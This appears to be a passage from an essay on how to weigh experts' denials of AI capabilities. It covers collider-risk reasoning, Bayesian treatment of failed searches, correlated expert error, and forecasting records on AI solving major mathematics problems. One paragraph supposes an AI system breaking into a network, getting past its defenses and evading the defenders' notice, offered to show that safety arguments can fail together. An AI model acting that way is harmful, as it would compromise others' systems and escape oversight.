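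Their main examples are particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States would create a form of matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for a very long time without harm, and one analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. That analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

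Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the case for safety after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weak evidence that such collisions are harmless, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. But when they corrected for this, they put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held up even though the argument for it was flawed.

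### Choosing the inputs

If an expert's figure is one in a billion, a flaw in the reasoning is more likely to have made it too low than too high, because nearly any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues give this answer to the objection that a flaw is equally likely to push the figure either way, which they accept in general. By the same reasoning, someone who is 99.9999 per cent sure that AI will soon be able to do something should become less sure.

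Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. The reply is that, with no plausible mechanism either way, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. Being unable to name a mechanism for an AI capability isn't enough to dismiss its risk in the same way, because there may be no comparable risk to cancel it.

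They also apply the method to their own paper. In one of their examples, the method raises the estimate of a risk from one in a billion to one in a million. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that their reasoning is wrong and the original estimate should stand, the weighted average is about one in ten million, still a hundred times the original.

The most serious difficulty is choosing $P(X \mid \text{flawed})$, and they admit that we usually have very little idea of it. The expert's own number hardly affects the result, so two guesses determine nearly all of it. For an argument that puts the chance of $X$ at one in a million, the totals are:

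| Chance of a flaw | If flawed, $X$ has a 0.1% chance | If flawed, 5% | If flawed, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |

A sensible starting point for $P(X \mid \text{flawed})$ is what the listener would have believed if the expert had never made the argument. For a collider, that may be very small. Nobody was trying to destroy the Earth, and a disaster would have required several speculative hypotheses to be true. Ord and colleagues were stricter about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. If the public would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, they calculated, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they wanted a reason for believing it was so low. (The collider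 has since run for years without harm, but someone who put the risk at one in a million would have expected that too.)

For many AI capabilities, the figure should be much higher, because companies are spending heavily to build more capable systems. If an argument that they will fail is flawed, there may be little else to stop them.

Leaving out the correction causes the clearest errors when the stated probability is very small. No human reasoning is reliable enough to support a probability below $10^{-40}$, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, co-author of a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of such probabilities in a talk at Oxford.

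### Failed searches as evidence

Sometimes an expert's only evidence is that people have looked for a method and found none. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a method exists, and that each search would find an existing method one time in ten. If there is a method, ten independent searches all miss it with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. If there is none, they are certain to fail. So

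$$P(\text{method exists} \mid \text{ten failures}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9^{10}}{0.5 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.5} \approx 0.26.$$

If each search would find an existing method 30 per cent of the time, the chance that one exists falls below 3 per cent. The answer therefore depends on how good the searches were, and a failed search reveals little about that. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written solutions to 372 major open problems in mathematics. According to Computational Complexity, these were under 10 per cent of the problems OpenAI had given the AI, although nearly every such problem has an answer. If a search would find an existing method 10 per cent of the time, one failure lowers the chance that a method exists from 50 per cent to only 47 per cent.

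The calculation also assumes that the searches fail independently, but searchers often use the same approach. One of the 372 problems asks how many colours are needed to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. For nearly 70 years mathematicians knew only that the answer lay between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four with a network of 1,581 points that needs at least five colours. The obvious next step was to look for a larger network that ruled out five. Gasarch (2026) writes in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* that when he heard OpenAI had ruled out five, he assumed the AI had done a clever search of this kind. The AI had instead proved that any such five-colouring would imply another with special properties, and that no colouring with those properties exists.

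Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a method exists, and ten searches fail to find one. If each search independently had a 30 per cent chance of finding an existing method, the chance that one exists would fall to less than 3 per cent. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that all the searches share a blind spot and would miss the method, it falls only to about 18 per cent. A thousand more searches of the same kind would lower it only to about 17 per cent.

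People may also have tried and failed to prove that no method exists, and a listener should count those failures too. In 1976 two mathematicians independently found a fast method for planning a tour through a set of points. Its tours are never more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest one. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) recounts that some experts thought no fast method could guarantee a better figure, and tried to prove it. They failed, and in 2020 Nathan Klein and colleagues lowered the figure by one part in $10^{36}$, which is too little to help anyone planning a tour but enough to prove those experts wrong.

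If ten attempts to find a method and ten attempts to rule one out were equally likely to succeed, their failures would cancel, and a 50 per cent chance that a method exists would stay at 50 per cent. Proofs of impossibility are usually harder, so failing to find one is weaker evidence that a method exists. If each attempt at a proof had only a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, the probability that a method exists would be 28 per cent instead of 26.

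### What counts as another attempt

Lance Fortnow's December 2026 denial shows how much the answer can depend on what counts as an attempt. He wrote in Computational Complexity that P does not equal NP, and that he would not see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, and he thinks we understand computation too poorly for that. He compared using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to cooperate on reaching the Moon.

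A reader named Patrick objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months or even days, so Fortnow might as well be confident that people would not solve the problem in hundreds of years. His example was the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. Proving it also required ruling out every possible arrangement, and mathematicians eventually did so with techniques that were not available when Kepler proposed it.

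Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of something that has not happened yet, makes the disagreement clearer. If every rate of success seemed equally likely at first and $n$ attempts have failed, the chance of at least one success in the next $m$ is $m/(n+m+1)$. The problem has been open for about 55 years. If each year counts as one attempt, the chance of a solution in the next ten years is $10/66$, or 15 per cent. If AI does 300 years' worth of research in that time, the chance is $300/356$, or 84 per cent. But Fortnow's point about cavemen is that more attempts of the same kind may achieve nothing, in which case neither estimate is much use.

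Open Philanthropy used a similar method in an older forecast of when somebody would build AI as capable as people in every area. It tried measuring attempts by time, researchers' working years and computing power, and estimated a chance of about 8 per cent by the end of 2036. Other choices that its author found plausible gave chances from 1 to 18 per cent.

Specialists with the same evidence can disagree by even more. Fortnow had rejected Ryan Williams's odds on P and NP, but in Computational Complexity he was more surprised by Williams's estimate of an 80 per cent chance that, roughly, every easily described logical truth has a short proof. A reply on Stack Exchange points out that Williams had warned that his numbers were not rigorous and that their relative sizes mattered more than their exact values.

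### The no-alternatives argument

In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) ask when a failure to find rivals to a theory is evidence for it. They had in mind theories that current experiments cannot test directly, such as string theory. They argue that if scientists have searched long and hard for rivals and found none, there are probably few, which makes the existing theory more likely to be right, in the sense of agreeing with all past and future observations.

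Let $y_k$ be the probability that there are $k$ rivals, $f_k$ the chance that scientists find none of them, and $t_k$ the chance that the present theory is right. They assume that neither $f_k$ nor $t_k$ rises as $k$ grows, and that the failed search affects the theory's chances only through the number of rivals. Writing $F$ for the failed search and $T$ for the claim that the theory is right, they prove in effect that

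$$P(T, F) - P(T)\,P(F) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,k} y_i\, y_k\,(t_i - t_k)(f_i - f_k).$$

The two differences in each term never have opposite signs, so the sum cannot be negative. It is positive if at least two possible numbers of rivals, each with a nonzero probability, differ in both $f_k$ and $t_k$, and the failed search then makes the theory more probable. This holds even if there may be infinitely many rivals, as long as that isn't certain.

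Dawid and colleagues concede that the effect may be small, because the scientists' failure could also mean that the problem is too difficult for them. Suppose there is an even chance that a method for doing something exists and, independently, an even chance that the problem is within the scientists' reach. If it is within reach, they would find an existing method 90 per cent of the time, and if it isn't, they would never find one. After they fail, the chance that a method exists falls from 50 to about 35 per cent, and the chance that the problem is beyond them rises from 50 to about 65 per cent.

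They suggest finding out which explanation is better by looking at the record of similar theories in the same field. If scientists there have often made successful predictions, there were probably few rivals to begin with. For methods, one could check how often a field has succeeded after failing for a long time. The 372 problems suggest that many past failures in mathematics were due to difficulty.

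Tushar Menon objected in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019) that the argument gives substantial support only if one chooses the initial probabilities $y_k$ in an implausible way, which he called gerrymandering. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the necessary values are plausible in a successful research field. Philippe van Basshuysen objected that the proof begs the question against empiricists, because it can convince only people who already accept that something other than a theory's own empirical evidence can support it. That objection matters less for denials, since a failed search for a method is ordinary evidence about whether one exists.

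Menon's objection matters more, because a denial needs stronger support than a theory does. If scientists pick a theory at random, its chance of being right is 1 in 11 when it has ten rivals and 1 in 3 when it has two. But if a search shows that there are probably two workable methods rather than ten, the denial is still false.

### The catch-all hypothesis

All these calculations need a probability for Rowbottom's $c$, the possibility that nobody has thought of. Philosophers call it the catch-all hypothesis, following Abner Shimony's 1970 work (cited in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*). They have no agreed way to choose its starting probability.

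In a discussion printed in Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2017), the statistician Dennis Lindley said that his probability for hypotheses other than those being considered might be $\varepsilon$, and that he did not care what it was so long as it was not one. George Barnard, also a statistician, replied that $\varepsilon$ could be anything up to 1, and that the choice of letter "has an emotional significance", presumably because mathematicians use it for very small quantities. He added that without knowing $\varepsilon$, one cannot compare probabilities from different experiments. If one expert gives a capability a 1 per cent chance and another gives it 10 per cent, they may agree about every known method and differ only in the probability they reserve for unknown ones.

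According to Error Statistics, Barnard conceded elsewhere in the discussion that adding "something else" to the list is quite workable if one can say in good faith that it is rather improbable. A physicist can say that about an unknown mechanism for perpetual motion, but it is much harder to say about an unknown mechanism that might give next year's AI systems a dangerous capability.

Giving the catch-all a probability of zero is the worst choice, because no evidence can then raise it. Even a small probability can matter a great deal, and *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) discusses when it is safe to leave out implausible alternatives. Suppose that in 1943 Lord Cherwell had given a 2 per cent chance to a German rocket that worked in some way he had not considered. If photographs like those from Peenemünde had a 50 per cent chance of turning up if there was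 such a rocket, and a 1 per cent chance otherwise, the photographs alone would have raised his 2 per cent to about 50.

As a partial remedy, Wenmackers proposes giving the catch-all a set of possible probabilities instead of a single one. When someone proposes a new theory, its probability comes out of the catch-all, and the probabilities of the old theories keep the same ratios to one another. A listener can do something similar by trying 1, 5 and 20 per cent for unknown methods. If these lead to different decisions, the decision depends on a number that nobody can justify, and a single estimate would hide that.

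### Ten experts with one assumption

Ten independent denials would be overwhelming evidence that something is infeasible. If experts deny 95 per cent of infeasible things and 40 per cent of feasible ones, each denial multiplies the odds against feasibility by 95/40, or 2.375. Ten multiply them by $2.375^{10}$, or about 5,700, which lowers a 20 per cent chance to about one in 23,000.

But experts in a field have usually read the same books, so they may share a false assumption. Suppose such an assumption leads all ten to deny the capability in 30 of every 100 feasible cases, and at least one dissents in the other 70. If all ten deny it in 95 of every 100 infeasible cases, their agreement leaves about a 7.3 per cent chance that the capability is feasible. A single denial leaves a 9.5 per cent chance, so the other nine lower it by only about 2 percentage points.

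The exponential time hypothesis was a shared assumption of this kind. As Computational Complexity points out, the results that rested on it may still be true, but anyone who had counted each as separate evidence that computation is hard would have been far too confident.

A listener should therefore ask each expert for her reasons, and count the different reasons instead of the experts. An expert who rejects the shared assumption but reaches the same conclusion adds more evidence than another who accepts it. It also helps to have people argue the other side. Ord and colleagues note that an advocate's wish to find safety or a protester's wish to find danger can bias their models. They recommend that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that it is real, and that each then criticise the other's work.

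One expert can also give several arguments that do not all depend on the same premise. Mangano did this with Steven Giddings in an analysis that Ord and colleagues praise. They argue that any black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate at once. If black holes did not evaporate, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, and the charged ones that cosmic rays make would already have done damage. If that is wrong too, black holes that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that all three fail would be one in a million, but if they shared a premise that had a one in 1,000 chance of being false, it would be at least one in 1,000.

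An expert might similarly argue that an AI system cannot break into a certain network because it lacks the skill, the network would block it even if it had the skill, and the defenders would notice if it got in. A system skilled enough to prove the first reason wrong would also be more likely to get past the network's defenses and go unnoticed, so multiplying the probabilities that each reason is wrong, as if they were independent, would understate the danger.

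## Checking denials about AI in mathematics and reasoning

Since 2022, several hundred forecasters and specialists have estimated how likely AI was to reach particular milestones in mathematics and reasoning by a given date, and the outcomes of some of these forecasts are already known.

An older denial, which had neither a date nor a probability, led to a dispute over what it had claimed. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND, partly in answer to a 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He reported that no program could yet play even amateur chess. He also argued that a strong player first senses which part of the board matters, whereas a program has to work through possible moves. In 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat him. AI researchers treated this as a refutation, but Dreyfus replied that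 he had described the programs of the day and had never said that a computer could not play chess. His reply was accurate, though his argument had encouraged readers to draw that broader conclusion. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus may have been right about how people play chess, but that did not limit how well a machine could play.

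### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, or superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. They answered 172 questions, and 38 of these now have known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

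| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from school competitions) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, and AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. This result alone can't show that the superforecasters reasoned badly, but all four together are harder to excuse. If they were independent, the chance of getting all of them would be

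$$0.093 \times 0.072 \times 0.201 \times 0.023 \approx \frac{1}{32{,}000}$$

on the superforecasters' figures, and about one in 500 on the experts' figures. But the results are not independent, because a better language model tends to score higher on every test. It is fairer to count them as one large surprise about the pace of progress, which both groups underestimated and the superforecasters underestimated more.

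The same people made the opposite error on climate technology, overestimating its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on both questions, and anyone who denied in 2022 that cheap green hydrogen would arrive by 2024 was right.

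A listener therefore can't correct for expert error by assuming that technology always moves faster than experts think. One likely reason for the difference is that a company can replace an AI model within months, while a hydrogen plant takes years to finance and build.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat the very simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule. If an expert's denial implies that a trend will stop, it is reasonable to ask why it should stop now.

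The Institute had also hoped to learn whose views on the distant future to trust. It found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so neither side can yet cite the scores in its favour. More questions can be scored in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent.

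### Odds on a Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman, who solved it, declined the money.

Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely AI was to solve one of the remaining six problems, or substantially assist in solving one. The panel has more than 330 specialists and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, whose median estimates were 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. Superforecasters and members of the public gave similar figures.

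The experts disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. A quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 10 per cent or less.

Many low forecasters pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next $t$ years is

$$1 - e^{-t/25}.$$

Counting from September 2025, this comes to about 9 per cent by the end of 2027, 19 per cent by the end of 2030 and 46 per cent by the end of 2040. For the two earlier dates, then, the median expert gave almost exactly the figure that the past record of human mathematicians would suggest. (The panel's question also required AI to have played a part, so the experts were allowing for some contribution from it, but for very little acceleration before 2030.)

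The low forecasters also gave reasons about AI itself. Several thought that language models could never do it and that "entirely new architectures" would be needed. One wrote that pattern matching does not extend to deep creativity. A mathematician observed that a gifted pupil can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Others noted that AI systems were still solving fewer than a tenth of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. One doubted that developers could train a model to surpass human experts, because training requires problems whose answers can be scored.

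High forecasters replied that mathematics does have a way to score answers, since a computer can check a proof. They expected gradual improvements in language models to be enough if people combined the models with proof checkers. Many also cited the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might finish within a year and a half. Low forecasters mostly ignored his statement or dismissed it as company talk. One expert instead cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about any of the problems.

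The president gave no date, so his denial is hard to assess. Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, made a more specific one. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* describes how he started an online discussion in March 2025 to counter claims he thought were exaggerated, which led him to bet that AI would not write a paper worthy of a leading journal. He had conceded the bet by August 2026.

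### How the Navier–Stokes problem fell

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density with velocity $\mathbf{u}$ and pressure $p$, they are

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}}{\partial t} + (\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla)\mathbf{u} = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{f}, \qquad \nabla\cdot\mathbf{u} = 0.$$

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side adds the effects of pressure, viscosity $\nu$ (which smooths out the motion), and any outside force $\mathbf{f}$. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. Since 1934 mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any of four statements as a solution. In statements A and B, smooth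 flows with no outside force stay smooth forever, and in C and D, a flow can break down under a smooth force.

On 3 September 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that it was increasingly realistic to expect a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem produced mainly by AI. Five days later OpenAI released one. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out, spinning faster as it shrinks. Anyone can choose a violent motion and use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it, but normally that force would become infinite too. Here the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity all become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth. This proves statements C and D.

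OpenAI began the work on 1 September after hearing a false rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had in fact proved a result about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The rumour led OpenAI to try every open Millennium problem with a new internal model. About a hundred copies of the model, working together for some 50 hours, first solved a different version of the Euler problem. The company then moved its resources to Navier–Stokes, where a group of roughly 10,000 agents reached a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

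The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the problem, or 13 million each, which is nearly as much as the Claude model wrote when it found the fast 3-SAT algorithm. The mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute as experts on the subject, and the computing and electricity cost an estimated $10 million or more, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). That is at least ten times the prize, so anyone who judged the chance of a solution by assuming that nobody would spend more than the prize money would have made a mistake similar to that of Cherwell's listeners, who assumed that nobody would pay for a very large rocket.

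Some might fairly call the outside force in OpenAI's result a loophole. Scientific American reported that OpenAI had solved the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it, but that many experts had in mind a fluid with no outside force, and it was unclear whether the method could work without one. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster, who also used AI heavily, released a proof that the equations can break down with no outside force, along with a version in Lean. After this, defenders of the old denials could no longer appeal to the wording of the problem.

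By either standard, an event that the median expert had given a 10 per cent chance of happening by 2027 happened well before 2027. Some low forecasters could still say they were right about the award, because they had noted that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it pays, which made any prize by 2027 almost impossible. OpenAI does not intend to claim the money, and the prizes remained unclaimed in early December 2026. But a listener learns nothing about what AI can do from a forecast that depends on a prize's waiting period.

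### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released a second result on the same day. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the function that for $s > 1$ is

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points, and the hypothesis is that those other points all have real part $\tfrac{1}{2}$. If it is true, the standard formula for how many primes lie below a large number $x$ is off by at most a little more than $\sqrt{x}$. For $x = 10^{12}$, there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the formula is off by about 38,000.

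Few people expected a proof so soon. Three months earlier, Howlett had correctly reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude could not prove the hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Tao had recently guessed 2050 for a proof with AI's help. Even after Navier–Stokes was solved, LEAP's superforecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that anybody would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, and prediction markets also gave low odds.

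Alpöge worked with Claude for months and published no paper. He released 17 million lines of Lean and explained in his announcement that the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*).

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics that people have written in Lean.) The communities first checked that the code proved the right theorem, since a flawless proof can be of a slightly different statement. Specialists had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several proof checkers, written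 by different people in different programming languages, then accepted every step. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that the code has 175,187 files and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

### Where the denials went wrong

The low forecasters who thought a new architecture was necessary made the same kind of mistake as Bickerton did with his shell. They had ruled out only one design, a language model that answers a question. OpenAI used thousands of copies of a model that could run code, look things up and message each other, along with a proof checker to test the result. OpenAI's account does not describe the internal model's architecture, so someone could still argue that a new one was necessary. But the high forecasters had named the combination of language models and proof checkers in advance.

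Half of the argument from creativity may be true. One specialist on the panel wrote that current AI could apply known techniques and get new results, but only results that "would be very easy for top working mathematicians". This would rule out AI solving a Millennium problem only if known techniques were too weak to solve one. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that the November proof for Navier–Stokes follows a route that specialists had expected. The proof starts with a computer-built approximate solution that keeps repeating its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. The doubtful premise, that known techniques were too weak, was about mathematics, and people who knew a great deal about AI had no special reason to be right about it.

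We don't yet know for the Riemann hypothesis. In March 2026 Tao said mathematicians were fairly sure that a proof would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. After a first look, he thinks the proof seems to draw on the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, a large web of conjectured links between number theory and other fields. The proof's 17 million lines may well contain a new connection. If they do, Tao was right about what the problem needed, and anyone who inferred that no machine would supply it was wrong.

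Forecasters who pointed to low scores on FrontierMath treated AI's current performance as a limit on what it could do. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that only a few years ago people mocked the leading models because they could not reliably multiply numbers. By the time LEAP asked its question, AI had already reached Olympiad gold. A Millennium problem is far harder than an Olympiad problem, but forecasters also had to estimate how quickly AI was crossing that gap, and AI crossed it in fourteen months.

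It is harder to judge how the forecasters treated Google DeepMind's statement. The company had an obvious interest in sounding close to success, and the year and a half it had given ended in July 2026 without a solution, so the low forecasters were right not to take the statement literally. But the company could see unpublished work, and the period it named ended only about two months before OpenAI's announcement, while the panel's median expert was off by much more. Some low forecasters still seem to have given the statement no weight.

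The Clay Institute's president was talking about the present and the near future, and in June 2025 he could cite the failure of every public system. His judgment of "very far away" held for about fifteen months. He was probably estimating from how long mathematicians would take to make the same progress.

### Whether a machine must succeed as mathematicians do

Several of these denials relied on the premise that a machine must solve a great problem the way a great mathematician would, through a deep idea that makes the difficulty disappear. Newcomb similarly assumed that a flying machine must fly the way a bird does. The Riemann proof is the best test of this premise so far, because no person could have produced it in its present form.

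Reading all 17 million lines at five seconds each, for eight hours every day, would take about eight years. Mathematicians could never have found a proof of that length by their usual methods, because they have to hold an argument in their heads, explain it to colleagues and find referees who will read it. These requirements exclude even valid proofs if they are too long for people, but a machine with a proof checker can search among those too. Someone who said that no proof was within reach was therefore talking only about proofs that people could write.

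A readable proof can be unreliable too. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 035* that within about eight hours several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Torres also describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its written one. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but the written argument has to be checked separately.

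Alpöge is an expert who guided Claude over many months, so the proof doesn't show that a machine can do this alone. OpenAI's agents came closer to working alone, though people chose the problems, moved agents between them and passed useful ideas from one group to another. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents didn't see Alpöge and Buckmaster's unpublished work, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. In both cases the machines built on what people had already discovered, so neither case refutes the premise that AI needs human mathematics to start from.

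Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes a widespread view among mathematicians that proofs had always stood in for the real goal of furthering human understanding. On that view, a proof nobody understands falls short, and Sanderson suggests giving more credit to good explanations. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) report in *After Math* that Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". A sceptic who says that AI does not understand mathematics may be right in the same way that Dreyfus was right about chess. But whether AI can do something dangerous is a question about effects, and it makes little difference to the people harmed whether the system understands what it does or whether anyone else can follow it.

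### What the cautious forecasters got right

Denials that AI would solve a particular problem have held up better than denials that it would solve any problem in a group. OpenAI's AI failed on most of the open problems it was given for the October release, so a bet against a solution to one picked at random would usually have won. Fortnow's prediction that he won't live to see P versus NP settled still stands, though it can't be confirmed in his lifetime. Low forecasts on LEAP were harder to get right, because a solution to any one of six problems was enough to prove them wrong.

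Williams also points out that AI models' skill at mathematics may not extend far beyond subjects like mathematics and coding. He imagines a world in which they solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Unlike most work, a proof can be checked immediately by a computer, so a system can try millions of steps and keep only those that work. The events of 2026 don't refute a sceptic who denies a capability in a field without such a check, but she should say whether the lack of a check is her reason.

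LEAP's forecasts about software have been mixed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in hours of an expert's work, before a model's success rate falls to 80 per cent. In spring 2026 the longest "time horizon" was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. Both forecasts imply rapid progress, with the horizon doubling about every seven months. They were also of the right order of magnitude, unlike the 2022 forecasts for AI.

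Even so, they left too little room for further progress. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the horizon had merely kept doubling every seven months, it would have passed six hours by the end of December.

A forecast can be hard to score even when it contains a number. In an earlier survey, in late 2025, the median expert on LEAP predicted that the best AI system would score 14 per cent in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented that the section had only 15 problems. The four best models had each solved one, and three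 different problems between them, while GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast was too low, but each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the gap between 14 and 33 per cent is about three problems.

LEAP's organisers asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events had most closely matched each of several AI scenarios, including one of rapid progress. The average expert expected 23 per cent to choose the rapid scenario. The Institute's report at first presented this as a 23 per cent probability of rapid progress. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that nobody had asked the experts for a probability.

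The objection is sound. Let $q$ be the chance of rapid progress, and suppose that a share $a$ of the panel would choose the rapid scenario if it came about and a share $b$ would choose it if it did not. The expected share is then

$$qa + (1-q)b.$$

If the panel would judge the matter unanimously and correctly, with $a$ at 100 per cent and $b$ at zero, an expected share of 23 per cent means $q$ is also 23 per cent. If the panel would be divided either way, with $a$ at 50 per cent and $b$ at 20, the same answer means $q$ is only 10 per cent. The Institute changed its report to use the question's wording. Anyone who had quoted the original version as the experts' odds against rapid progress would have credited them with a denial they never made.

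## Checking denials about AI and biological weapons

Most forecasters expected too little of AI in mathematics. In biology, specialists underestimated how soon AI systems would outdo virologists on virology questions, but then overestimated how much those systems would help untrained people in a laboratory.

People who argue about AI and biological weapons often treat three claims as one: that a model contains the knowledge to do something dangerous, that a novice can do it with the model's help, and that large-scale harm will follow. A model can contain knowledge that a novice cannot put into practice, and a novice who succeeds in a laboratory would still have much more to do to cause an epidemic. Most sceptics focus on whether a novice can succeed with a model's help.

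### The argument from tacit knowledge

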